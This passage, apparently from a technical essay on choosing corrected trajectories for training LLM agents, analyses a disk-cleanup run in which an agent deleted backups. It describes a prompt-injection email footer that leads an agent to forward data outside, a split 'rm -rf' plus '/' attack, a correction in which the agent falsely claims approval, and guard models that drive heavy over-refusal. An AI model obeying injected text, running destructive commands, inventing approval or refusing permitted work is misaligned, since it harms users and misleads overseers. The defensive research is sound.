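*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It handles added text better, because putting "cat RETENTION.txt &&" in front of a command takes only three insertions when counted in tokens, and the rest still matches. But it is no better at reflecting danger. Counted in characters, changing "/backup" to "/build-cache" takes nine edits, while changing it to the more dangerous "/" takes only six.

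*Semantic similarity* compares numerical representations of what two texts mean. In *CausalFlow*'s tests, the similarity between a step and its proposed replacements averaged between 0.90 and 0.97 on each of the four benchmarks, so nearly every edit looked small.

The researchers also checked how often the measures would lead to the same replacement. They generated five proposals per step and looked at the 851 steps where at least two proposals succeeded, since the measure can affect the choice only in those steps.

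| Benchmark | Steps compared | Token score and edit distance agree | Token score and semantic similarity agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 615 | 96% | 90% |
| MBPP (Python programs) | 82 | 84% | 73% |
| SealQA Hard (web search) | 48 | 58% | 54% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical browsing) | 106 | 58% | 52% |
| All four | 851 | 88% | 82% |

The overall figure of 88% mostly reflects school mathematics, which supplied 72% of the steps. On the other three benchmarks together, the token score and edit distance agreed about 67% of the time. Where only two proposals succeeded, random choices would agree half the time, so the results for the browsing tasks may be only slightly better than chance. The paper recommends edit distance for those tasks. The lower figures are probably more relevant here, because agents that search the web and use tools seem closer to the disk-space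 case than agents that solve school mathematics.

When the researchers stopped ranking replacements by minimality, the edits became larger but the repair rate hardly changed, though the paper gives no figures for this test. The result is unsurprising, because the ranking only chooses among replacements that have already succeeded. Any benefit of smaller edits would have to appear in training, and the researchers did not test that.

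A high minimality score also means little without a success rate. An unedited answer scores 1.00, and on GSM8K, Self-Refine's revisions scored 0.99 but repaired only 2.9% of failures.

Even within the paper, the scores are hard to compare. On MedBrowseComp, the repairs that *CausalFlow* chose have an average score of 0.84, while the proposals in its comparison of measures have an average token score of 0.18. Choosing the best of several proposals seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the two figures may come from different pieces of text.

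### At most *k* changed actions

Counting actions avoids most problems of wording. Tsirtsis and colleagues look for the best sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ actions. Let $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ be the recorded actions, $a'_1, \ldots, a'_T$ the alternatives, and $R(s, a)$ the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. With the steps numbered from 1, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s'_t, a'_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}[a'_t \neq a_t] \leq k.$$

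The limit has to hold however the alternative run unfolds. The expectation uses $P_t(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after step $t$ given what happened in the recorded run. The method gets this probability from a Gumbel-max model.

The solution works backwards from the last step. Let $V_t(s, c)$ be the highest expected reward from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$ with $c$ changes left. At each step, one can either keep the recorded action and all $c$ changes, or take a different action and have $c - 1$ left:

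$$V_t(s, c) = \max\left\{ R(s, a_t) + \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s, a_t)\, V_{t+1}(s', c), \;\; \max_{a \neq a_t}\left[ R(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t+1}(s', c-1) \right] \right\}.$$

When $c = 0$, only the first option remains, and after the last step $V$ is zero. The best achievable value for the whole run is $V_1(s_1, k)$. The calculation must track the number of changes left as well as the state because the best action depends on both.

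With $n$ states and $m$ possible actions, the program fills in about $nTk$ values. For each value, it compares $m$ actions, summing over $n$ possible next states for each action, so the running time grows as $n^2mTk$. For five states, 11 actions, 20 steps and three changes, this is about 16,500 basic operations. Listing every action sequence with up to three changes would take far longer, since there are about 1.16 million. Estimating the probabilities takes longer than the search, at about a minute per recorded run in the paper's synthetic experiments.

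Tsirtsis and colleagues prove by induction that the result is optimal for the given model. The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the best point to make a change can depend on how the run unfolds.

### Three changes to a course of therapy

The main experiment used records from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. Tsirtsis and colleagues took the 73 patients who had attended at least 10 of a possible 20 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms, on five levels, based on a questionnaire the patient filled in at each session. The action was the session's theme, which the researchers sorted into 11 groups. The reward was higher for milder symptoms. They gave a reward of minus infinity to any theme that never occurred in the data at a given severity, so the method could not recommend it at that severity.

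According to the model, changing up to three themes would have helped most patients only a little. The expected outcome improved by more than 3% for a fifth of patients. One patient's outcome would have improved by 9.5%, with the recommended changes clustered at sessions 10, 13 and 16. Session 10 came as the patient was getting worse after a partial recovery. The method repeatedly replaced work on thought patterns with work on activity. A clinical psychologist involved in the trial found this sensible because patients with severe symptoms often find it very hard to work on their thoughts.

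Allowing more changes barely raised the average outcome. Random changes lowered it, and more so as $k$ grew. A greedy method that looked only one session ahead also did worse than the full search, whose advantage was largest when $k$ was small.

In a synthetic experiment with 20 states and ten actions, more changes brought larger gains. But when the environment was very unpredictable, the number of different recommended sequences also grew quickly with $k$. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore suggest keeping $k$ low if a person has to review the results.

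The gains are a model's predictions, because nobody treated these patients a second time. The model learned from at most 1,460 sessions, and the paper tested only this one real dataset. The experiment does show that limiting changes can produce advice short enough for an expert to judge.

### The scores of the five corrections

To apply the method to the disk-space run, suppose completing the task scores +5 and an unauthorised deletion scores −10. The original run freed enough space but deleted the backups, so it scores −5. The table also shows how much data each version deletes, and how much data is on either its final disk or the original run's final disk but not both.

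| Version | Actions changed | Score | Data deleted | Difference from the original run's disk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | −5 | 120 GB | 0 GB |
| A (refuses) | 1 | 0 | 0 GB | 120 GB |
| B (claims approval) | 0 | −5 | 120 GB | 0 GB |
| C (deletes the cache) | 1 | 5 | 55 GB | 175 GB |
| D (reads the rules, then deletes the cache) | 2 | 5 | 55 GB | 175 GB |
| E (deletes the log archive) | 1 | 5 | 60 GB | 180 GB |

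A counts as one change because refusing ends the run, so the agent never reaches the later decisions. B gains nothing because the method counts actions and the reward depends on what happened to the files. A false sentence in the agent's thought affects neither the count nor the reward.

The result of the recursion depends on the choice at step 2. If no changes are left, the agent deletes /backup, which scores −10, and later gains 5, for a total of −5. With one change left, keeping the deletion still gives −5 at best, because no later action restores the backups. Deleting /build-cache or the log archive instead gives 5. A second change can't improve on 5, so the method stops at C or E, and nothing in the scores favors D. The scores leave out what the agent knew when it acted, so D may still be the better correction.

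D counts as two changes partly because it happens to have the same number of actions as the original. Its four actions are listing the disk, reading the file, deleting the cache and reporting, and they differ from the original's at steps 2 and 3. Suppose D also checked the free space before reporting, as the original did. It would then have five actions, with those after the file read one place later than in the original. If we add an idle fifth step to the original so that the lengths match, the count rises from two to four. The same kind of shift, in tokens rather than actions, gave the file read a token score of 0. Edit distance over whole actions would avoid this problem by counting one insertion and one substitution.

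The recursion can't run as written on a language-model agent because it needs short lists of states and actions. The agent's state is the entire text so far, and its action can be any text the model can produce. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to continuous actions and notes that the original handles only discrete ones. When actions are continuous, the number of changed actions is a poor measure of edit size, because a tiny adjustment counts as much as a drastic one.

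Developers can instead propose a few replacements for each step and replay them. With three proposals per step, a 66-step run needs 198 replays to cover every single change and another 19,305 to cover every pair. That is probably one reason methods such as *CausalFlow* change one step at a time. But they recompute everything after that step, so a one-step edit can change many later actions. Tsirtsis and colleagues would count all of those as changes.

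### Size on the disk

The last two columns of the table measure an edit by its effects, and the result depends on which state the edit is compared with. Compared with the original run's final disk, B is the smallest correction because it leaves the same files missing. C and D are among the largest because they keep 120 GB that the original deleted and delete 55 GB that it kept. A good correction of a harmful action has to produce a final disk that is very different from the original's.

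Comparing each result with the disk as it was before the run gives a more sensible order. C and D delete 55 GB each, E deletes 60 GB and B deletes 120 GB. But A now comes first because it refuses the task and deletes nothing, so this measure is useful only for comparing corrections that complete the task.

Measuring effects also removes the penalty on D. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, so C and D are the same size. Measuring effects separates the two commands that had the same token score, too, since "rm -r /build-cache" removes 55 GB and "rm -r /", if the machine allowed it, would remove everything. Gigabytes are still a crude unit, because a small file of passwords can matter more than a large cache.

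### A limit, a target or a price

Tsirtsis and colleagues limit the number of changes and look for the best outcome. One can also set a target outcome $R^{*}$ and look for the fewest changes that reach it:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}[a'_t \neq a_t] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s'_t, a'_t)\right] \geq R^{*}.$$

(If the number of changes varies with how the run unfolds, one would minimise the largest number that could be needed.)

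With a target of 5, this version picks C or E. With a limit of two changes, C, D and E all tie. The program replaces its current best choice at a step only when another scores strictly higher, so which of the three it picks would depend on the order in which it lists the actions. A limit therefore rules out large edits but does not favour smaller ones among those it allows.

One calculation can serve both purposes, because computing the answer for $k$ changes also produces the answers for every smaller number of changes. A developer can then pick the smallest number that reaches the target. In the disk-space run, the value rises from −5 with no changes to 5 with one change and then stays there, so the right number is easy to see. In the therapy data, the value rose so gradually that any choice of $k$ would be somewhat arbitrary.

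Another option is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each change and choose the run with the highest score. C would score $5 - \lambda$ and the unedited run −5, so the unedited run scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is above 10. This makes penalties a poor choice for safety corrections, because a developer with a strong enough preference for short edits would accept the deletion of the backups.

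*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* looks for the fewest changes that reach a target under every model consistent with the data. Its example is a patient with sepsis. According to the best estimate, changing one dose would have prevented a bad outcome, but in another model that fits the data, the patient deteriorates whatever the dose at that step, so one change is not enough. A correction that has to work with more certainty may therefore have to be larger.

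All of these versions edit a single recorded path. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) contrasts this with work by Kobialka and colleagues, who look for the smallest change to a whole strategy that makes it reach good states with high probability. Changing the strategy is arguably closer to what a developer wants, because training does the same, but the size of that change can't be measured from one edited path.

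### Extra steps that save effort

Counting changes gives every change the same weight and ignores their order. *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (Naumann and Ntoutsi, 2021) describes a person who wants a higher salary and could get a degree, move to the United States and become a developer. Every order leads to the same final situation, so any distance between start and finish is the same for all of them. But order matters in this example because studying is cheaper outside the United States, and a developer job is easier to get with a degree and in the United States.

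Their model gives each action $i$ the cost

$$c_i = b_i \cdot g_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the direct effort and $g_i$, between 0 and 1, is a discount earned by earlier actions. Moving first, then changing jobs and then studying costs 27.5 units in total. Studying first, then moving and then changing jobs costs 22.5. It also follows that adding an action can lower the total, if the action saves more on later steps than it costs.

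This could reverse the order of C and D. Suppose deleting a directory without checking the rules costs 10 units because of the risk, reading the rules costs 1, and reading them first halves the cost of the deletion. Then C costs 10 and D costs 6, although D changes more actions. These numbers are invented, and Naumann and Ntoutsi also had to supply their discounts by hand. In their experiment on census data, most of the lowest-cost plans still had at most three actions, so allowing useful extra steps did not make the plans very long.

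Limiting the size of each step has side effects. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) discusses FACE, a method that leads a person from a refusal to an approval through a chain of real cases, each within $\varepsilon$ of the last. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the chain becomes extremely long, and people in unusual situations may have no neighbour close enough to start from. Similarly, limiting the words changed per step would encourage editors to spread a correction over many steps, and limiting the number of changed steps would encourage them to rewrite one step completely. Small and colleagues drop FACE's distance limit and allow a long step if similar cases exist along the way.

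### One feature, a short distance or a typical case

Results from ordinary recourse show how much the choice of measure matters. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on four datasets, using up to 50 people with unfavourable predictions for each test. The table shows three methods applied to a linear model on a credit dataset with 20 features. All three found a valid change for everyone tested.

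| Method | Features changed | Distance moved | Distance from real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoGS | 1.0 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| The method of Wachter and colleagues | 7.7 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| CFVAE | 12.8 | 2.137 | 0.026 |

The last column gives the average distance to the five most similar people in the training data, so a lower figure means a more plausible result. CoGS is best on sparsity because it changes a single feature, though by a fairly large amount. The method of Wachter and colleagues is best on proximity but changes nearly eight features. CFVAE is best on plausibility, but its profiles are far from where people started and differ in about 13 features.

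The conflict is sometimes milder. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with only seven features, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed one feature and moved people a very short distance. A method called Gravitational moved them even less, but it succeeded for only 10% of people, and the averages include only successes. A method can appear to make small edits because it solves only the easiest cases, or hardly any, as with Self-Refine's score of 0.99.

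Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case and that distances are only proxies for whether a person can act on the advice. They ran their tests on tables of numbers and categories. They expect text to need fundamentally different measures of size and plausibility, so the trade-offs for trajectories could be quite different.

### When to prefer the smaller edit

Small edits make training pairs clearer and preserve what already worked. On MedBrowseComp, Self-Refine corrected 12 wrong answers, but overall accuracy fell from 34.9% to 33.5%, so it must have also changed about 19 right answers to wrong ones. Comparing it with *CausalFlow* is a little unfair to Self-Refine, because *CausalFlow* edits only runs already known to have failed.

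Some failures have no small fix. *CausalFlow* had its lowest repair rate on SealQA Hard, where, according to the paper, many runs failed because the agent had not found the necessary information. Rewording one step can't supply that information. In such cases, a method that strongly prefers small edits would select whatever minor change is just enough to pass the judge.

Developers should therefore probably use size only to choose among corrections that have already completed the task safely on replay. They should count actions rather than words, and give very little weight to actions that only read. A small weight is still useful, because otherwise corrections could fill up with pointless checks. Counted this way, C and D are almost the same size, as each replaces one deletion with another. The command "rm -r /" is no larger than C, so a developer has to rule it out by its effects before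 comparing sizes.

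## Whether the agent could have known to act that way

C and E changed the fewest actions of the corrections that freed enough space and left the backups alone. But at step 2 the agent did not know that the rules allow deleting caches, which C relies on, or that the log archive exists, which E relies on. Someone who writes a correction after a failure often knows such facts from the investigation that followed, but the trained model will have to act without them.

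### What an agent can change and what it can only find out

Recourse methods limit their advice to actions a person can take. Karimi and colleagues point out that what a person can do also depends on conditions. A person's age can only go up, a person on a temporary visa can't apply for credit, and a patient may have heart surgery only after medication has controlled their blood pressure. Tools and permissions create similar conditions for agents. Software may let an agent read files but not delete them, or allow a deletion only after the owner has approved it.

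*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits that differ from person to person. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that are generally possible, each person $u$ has a smaller set $\mathcal{F}_u \subseteq \mathcal{F}$. Hard constraints remove a feature from that set, while soft constraints only penalize changing it. The same feature can also be under one person's direct control but not another's. For example, one person can raise their savings by selling possessions, while another can do so only by earning more.

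Agents differ in the same way. A model may have permission to delete files at one company but not at another, so a correction recorded at the first may be impossible at the second. Budde and colleagues have to ask people what they can't change, but a developer can usually read an agent's tools and permissions from its configuration.

Permissions should be hard constraints. In the experiments by Budde and colleagues, soft constraints did not stop the method from recommending changes to the features people least wanted to change. Similarly, penalising unauthorised deletions would probably still let some through. But hard constraints made the recommendations less plausible and less often valid. For an agent, there may similarly be no permitted correction that completes the task. The best target is then to stop and explain the problem.

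An agent's information, like a credit score, changes only as a consequence of other actions. The agent can open the file that contains the retention rules or ask the owner to approve a deletion, but it can't decide that it knows the rules or has the approval. B is wrong because it treats approval as something the agent can write for itself.

| Correction | Fact it relies on | Does the agent have it when it acts? |
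| --- | --- | --- |
| A (refuses) | None | Not needed |
| B (claims approval) | The owner approved | No, and it is false |
| C (deletes the cache) | The rules allow deleting caches | No |
| D (reads the rules, then deletes the cache) | The rules allow deleting caches | Yes, because it reads them first |
| E (deletes the log archive) | The archive exists and the agent may delete it | No |

E would pass a check of tools and permissions if the agent had the right to delete the archive, since the command would have run. But nothing in the listing pointed to the archive, so the agent could only have guessed its path. The rules in RETENTION.txt don't cover logs either. A developer could turn E into a sound correction by adding steps in which the agent searches for large files, finds the archive and asks for permission to delete it.

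### Right on this server, wrong as a rule

C worked because this server's rules happened to allow deleting the cache. Suppose that 20% of servers with the same listing protect it. As in the previous section, completing the task scores +5 and an unauthorised deletion scores −10. An agent that follows C deletes the cache everywhere. An agent that follows D reads the file and, where the cache is protected, stops to ask, which scores 0. On average they score

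$$V(C) = 0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times (5 - 10) = 3, \qquad V(D) = 0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 4.$$

If a share $p$ of servers protects the cache, C is worth $5 - 10p$ and D is worth $5 - 5p$, so D leads by $5p$. They tie only when no server protects the cache, which is why they had equal scores in the previous section, which considered a single server with known rules. Reading the file is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than $5p$, which is one point here.

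The gap between C and D also depends on whether the agent can undo its action. Suppose the server keeps deleted files for a week, and restoring a protected cache takes one point off the score. On a protected server, C then ends with no space freed and a score of −1, so its average rises to 3.8, only 0.2 below D's. An agent therefore needs to know more before an irreversible action than before one it can undo, and C might be good enough on a server that keeps deleted files.

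The smallest fix in hindsight and the best rule in advance are answers to two different problems:

$$a^{\text{hindsight}} \in \arg\max_a R(a, w), \qquad a^{\text{advance}} \in \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(a, W) \mid s_t\big].$$

Here $w$ is the actual state of the disk and its rules, $W$ ranges over every state that fits the history $s_t$, and $R$ includes the results of whatever the agent does after action $a$. In the first problem, reading RETENTION.txt adds nothing because the developer already knows what it says. Because smaller edits are preferred, the developer then removes the reading step and ends up with C.

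### Copying someone who knows more

The same difficulty arises whenever a learner imitates a better-informed teacher. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person who moves around an obstacle that a robot can't see. The robot learns to make the detour even when there is no obstacle.

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the resulting difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap*. They illustrate it with a row of doors. The first door has a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the student can find only by trial and error. One of the other doors, chosen at random each time, has a reward of 2, and the rest have a reward of −2. The teacher knows which door has the reward of 2 and opens it. A student that copies the teacher learns to open one of the unlocked doors at random. With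 four doors, its average reward is −2/3, whereas entering the code would earn 1.

Weihs and colleagues prove that this is what imitation produces in general. If $f(S)$ is the part of the state $S$ that the student can see, and $\mu$ is the distribution of states in the training data, the student that imitates best follows

$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big].$$

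In other words, for each observation $o$, it learns the average of what the teacher does in all the states that look like $o$.

Suppose an annotator who knows each server's rules sets the target for step 2 to deleting the cache on the 80% of servers that allow it, and to stopping and asking on the other 20%. Every target is right for its server, and an agent with the annotator's knowledge would score 4. But the listings look the same on both kinds of server, so the trained model learns to delete the cache 80% of the time regardless of the rules. It scores $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 0 = 2.4$, which is worse than the 3 it would score by always deleting the cache.

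Correcting only failures can make the result even worse. If the agent already deletes caches, it fails only on the 20% of servers that protect them, so every training target is to stop. Because the formula averages over the training data, a model trained only on these targets will always stop and score 0. D scores 4, the same as the fully informed annotator, because the agent finds out which kind of server it is on.

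The annotator's targets never include opening RETENTION.txt, because the annotator doesn't need to open it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about informed experts in general, who never demonstrate the exploration their students need.

*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four published methods for training models that answer questions about images. In each, a student model that sees the full image learns to imitate a teacher that sees an enlarged crop of the relevant detail. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but after training, the four students used it on between 7.1% and 58.7% of questions. They also answered "yes" to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often. When the researchers forced a student to zoom, it still chose the right area, so it apparently still knew how to use the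 tool but did so less often.

Further training can't remove all of this error. If $T_S$ is the teacher's distribution over answers in case $S$, $p_X$ is the student's distribution given what it sees, $X$, and $\bar{T}_X$ is the average of the teacher's distributions over the cases that look like $X$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(T_S \,\|\, p_X) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(T_S \,\|\, \bar{T}_X) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar{T}_X \,\|\, p_X).$$

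KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Training can reduce the last term to zero, but it can't remove the middle term while the student receives only $X$. For the annotator's targets, the middle term is about 0.50 with natural logarithms, and it falls to zero once the agent has read the rules.

As a remedy, Dai, Chen and colleagues propose LEAP, a training method that rewards the model for zooming in on the right area and teaches it to zoom when its direct answers tend to be wrong. A four-billion-parameter student model kept 87% of its zoom calls and averaged 5.49 points more than the plain imitation method on six benchmarks. Answering questions about images is much simpler than agent tasks, but zooming in before answering closely parallels opening a file before deleting something.

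### A repair prompt that contains the answer

The prompt used to produce a correction can also introduce hidden information. *CausalFlow* gives its repair model the correct answer for reference. Removing the answer lowered the share of successful proposals by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp, but did not lower it on the Python problems. On GSM8K's school math problems, the share barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.4%.

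The loss on SealQA Hard is about a third of the successful proposals, but the comparison covered only 21 failed runs. Because of rate limits, the mathematics test used a different model from the main experiment, so it is weaker evidence about the original repairs.

The paper attributes this to the strict checks in mathematics and programming, which narrow down the possible repairs, while search tasks leave more room for the answer to guide the repair. Another explanation seems at least as likely. A school mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas the answer to a search question may be on a page the agent never opened. A repair model that knows the answer can put it into a search query or state a conclusion that no opened page supports. A model trained on such repairs could learn to make claims it has no evidence for. The paper maintains that the instruction not to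 use the answer keeps the repairs valid, but that is hard to accept for SealQA Hard, given the loss of 21 points.

Removing the answer from the prompt does not remove all the hindsight, because the verifier still has the answer. Suppose a question has ten equally plausible sources, and each of three proposals uses one chosen at random. There is a 27% chance that at least one proposal uses the right source. If one does, the verifier keeps it, and the guess looks like an informed choice in the resulting pair.

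For capable models, seeing the solution may not help much in choosing a good continuation. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared continuations chosen with and without the solution in view, at about 150 points where reasoning models had made an error. Seeing the solution raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The rate went from 73.7% to 74.3% for a model with four billion, and from 80.5% to 79.3% for one with eight billion. Only the smallest model's gain was reliable. Developers with stronger repair models might therefore lose little by withholding the solution, at least on problems that the model can solve by reasoning.

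### Feedback that the deployed agent will not receive

FATE, the method of Yin and colleagues, uses hindsight at a different point. The model that failed a task $q$ writes the corrected trajectory $\tau^{+}$ from a repair prompt, which contains the task, the failed trajectory $\tau$ and the verifier's feedback $v$. If the correction passes the filters, supervised training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\tau^{+} \mid q, \tau, v).$$

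The later reinforcement-learning stage uses the same kind of prompt. In deployment, however, the agent sees neither a failed attempt nor feedback. Training for that situation would minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(\tau^{+} \mid q)$ instead. FATE directly trains the agent to repair a failure that someone has already diagnosed. Some of that skill seems to carry over, since the trained models also do better on held-out tasks. The paper does not discuss the mismatch, and none of its ablations measures how much it matters.

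One of its examples shows what the extra information can do. A user asks an agent to find the latest email from a travel coordinator and add the flight's arrival time to a note. A footer in the email tells the agent to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. The feedback is that the agent followed an injected instruction. In the chosen repair, the agent opens the email again, ignores the footer and updates the note.

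This is a sound target even though the feedback revealed the problem, because the footer is in the email and an attentive agent could see that it contradicts the user's request. The model could also have made a worse repair by copying the arrival time from the failed trajectory into the note without opening the email. A verifier that checked only the note would have passed that repair.

Dropping the failed trajectory and feedback from the training prompt would match deployment better, but it would make a repair that relies on information from them more dangerous. The model could no longer copy the arrival time from an earlier attempt, so it would learn to write down a time it has never seen. Developers should therefore probably train on the shorter prompt, but they should first check that each target uses only information the agent would have.

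*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student writes a solution from the problem alone, while the teacher is also given the reference solution and supplies a probability for each possible next token. This suits mathematics, where the solution follows from the problem, but Dai, Chen and colleagues cite work linking this kind of training to overconfidence and the loss of intermediate reasoning.

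### A clearer view of the same facts

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, give the writer of the targets a fuller description than the trained model gets, but one that adds no facts. They study attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. In their example, the user first asks for a function that returns "rm -rf" and then for one that returns "/". No message contains the whole command, but the last one asks the agent to call both functions and run the combined result, which would delete everything on the machine.

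The researchers create a target by describing the harmful objective openly to the same model and sampling several responses. They keep one that is safe and ends the task with a valid stop action, and pair it with the original conversation, in which the request is still split into pieces. A small add-on called ReDiR learns to read the conversation and pass a summary of the danger to the main model, whose weights do not change.

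The pairing is fair because each training example starts after the user's last message, when the history already contains every piece of the command. The open description makes the danger easier to see but reveals no later instructions. The researchers also discard conversations in which the harm has already happened. If they had paired the same target with the first message, the target would have depended on messages the model had not yet received, and the model might have learned to refuse harmless programming requests.

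The study trained models on 55 file-system tasks and tested them on 295 tasks with other tools. The attack success rate fell from 59.0% to 6.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 41.0% to 0% for Ministral-3-8B and from 63.4% to 6.8% for Gemma-4-E4B. There were no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks, although a true rate of up to about 6% is consistent with that result. Since every safety target is a stop action, the study doesn't show whether the approach can teach an agent a better way to finish a legitimate task.

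A further experiment suggests that enough information alone does not make a target work well. The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B as the main model, varied which model wrote the targets, and tested the results on 30 harmful tasks. No attacks succeeded with the model's own targets, compared with 3.3% with targets from a larger Qwen model and 13.3% and 36.7% with targets from two models of other families. Responses in the model's own style were probably easier for it to reproduce.

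### When the history is enough

*RAIL* (2026) gives a condition under which a student can copy a teacher exactly. For corrections, let $h$ be everything the writer of the target knew. The condition is that

$$a_t^{+} \perp h \mid s_t,$$

meaning that once the history $s_t$ is known, the writer's extra knowledge makes no difference to the choice of target. The annotator who used each server's rules violates this. An annotator who deletes the cache on every server satisfies it, because that choice doesn't depend on the rules at all. But that annotator still teaches C, which is worth 3 when the agent could get 4. So the history has to justify the target as well as determine it, and the target should do at least as well on average as the other actions available at that point.

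A practical test is to imagine or build two environments with identical histories that differ in one hidden fact. If the corrected action is acceptable in both, the history is enough for the agent to choose it. C fails this test because one of two identical-looking servers may protect its cache. E fails because one of them may have no archive. D passes if the agent acts on what it reads. The targets for ReDiR also pass, since running the combined command would be harmful on almost any machine where someone sent those messages.

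The simplest way to get such targets is to show the writer only the history up to the step being corrected. In the bug-fixing experiment by Lauffer and colleagues, the expert took over with the student's history and no diagnosis of what had gone wrong. Weihs and colleagues also found that students learn better policies from teachers whose view is closer to their own. The verifier can still use everything that is known to reject targets. However, a writer without hints will solve fewer of the hard cases, so this method yields fewer targets.

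If the writer of a correction has already seen the answer, a second model can check whether the corrected action was predictable from what the agent could see. ADVISOR (Weihs et al.) trains an extra model to predict the teacher's action from what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where those predictions succeed and learns mostly from rewards elsewhere. A correction that is hard to predict should only be examined more closely, not rejected for that reason alone, because the agent has just failed at this step and similar models may rarely produce even a well-justified action there.

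*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) changes the teacher instead, penalising it for actions the student can't reproduce from its own observations. A developer could similarly instruct the writer to prefer corrections in which the agent looks up whatever the next action depends on.

Sometimes the agent could not have looked up what made its action unsafe. Suppose it had read RETENTION.txt, deleted the cache as the rules allowed, and destroyed files that another team had stored there without telling anyone. A target in which the agent leaves the cache alone would contradict the rules it had just read and teach it to ignore them on other servers. The developer should instead correct the retention file or the agent's permissions and leave the agent's behaviour as it was.

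## Keeping the legitimate task intact

Correction A relies on no hidden facts, changes one decision and harms nothing, but it leaves the disk full. The user was entitled to ask for more space, and the server's rules allowed a way to provide it. A developer can't discard every refusal, because refusing is the right correction for some failures. That depends on whether the agent could have done all or part of the work within the rules.

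### Why ranking by safety alone favours refusal

Suppose a developer scores the security of each candidate from 0 to 1 and keeps the one with the highest score. An agent that does nothing can hardly break a rule, so A scores close to 1. D deletes files, which always carries some risk, so it may score a little lower. In that case, the developer keeps A. Much the same will happen with other failures, because a refusal is available for every task and is easy to write.

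A low attack success rate doesn't show that an agent can still complete its legitimate tasks. For tasks with planted instructions, *AgentDojo* (2024) reports the share of attacks that succeed separately from the share of user tasks that the agent completes. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two guard models that check an agent's plan before it acts. In tests with an agent based on Qwen3-32B and attacks planted in tool outputs, the first guard let 4.24% of attacks succeed, but the agent refused 94.63% of the time and completed 0.59% of the tasks. With the second guard, 6.05% of attacks succeeded, and the agent refused 13.90% of the time and completed 61.59% of the tasks.

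Other defences have the same problem. *Kairos* (2026) reports two defences that kept attack success low but completed only 0.6% and 5.8% of tasks under attack. In *CT0* (2026), a fixed pattern filter stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 when unguarded. Strengthening a model's tendency to refuse doesn't seem to help much either. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) restored the internal signal behind refusals while models were choosing tool calls. In four of the five models, this reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls, mostly by removing the call instead of making it safe.

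Agents keep more of the task when the guard explains what to change. The better guard in Sun and colleagues' comparison can return "update" as well as "proceed" or "refuse", and with an "update" it gives the agent written advice for revising the plan. *LEANGUARD* (2026) blocks forbidden tool calls and identifies the obligation each call failed to meet. Models corrected their calls more often with this feedback than after a denial alone.

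For choosing corrections, the simplest remedy is to require usefulness before comparing safety:

$$\arg\max_{a'} \; z_{\text{sec}}(a') \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{\text{util}}(a') \geq \kappa_{\text{util}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{sec}}$ and $z_{\text{util}}$ score a candidate $a'$ on security and usefulness, and $\kappa_{\text{util}}$ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. A frees no space, so any sensible threshold excludes it. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a related constraint during training that limits refusals of safe prompts. It detects refusals by opening phrases such as "I cannot". This would be too crude for agents, because an agent that has done everything it is allowed to do could open its report the same way.

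### Four situations and their corrections

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) counts a refusal as correct if the policy in force prohibits the action and as over-refusal if the policy permits it. Corrections need a slightly finer division, because some permitted tasks need approval and others can't be finished within the rules.

| Situation | Disk-space version | Right correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
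| Harmful request | The user wants the backups gone so that auditors cannot read them | Refuse, and suggest a harmless alternative if there is one |
| Permitted task with a safe route | The original task | D |
| Permitted task that needs approval | There is no cache, and only deleting /backup would free 40 GB | Ask the owner, then follow the answer |
| No safe route | The cache holds 25 GB, and nobody can reach the owner of the backups | Delete the cache, stop and report the shortfall |

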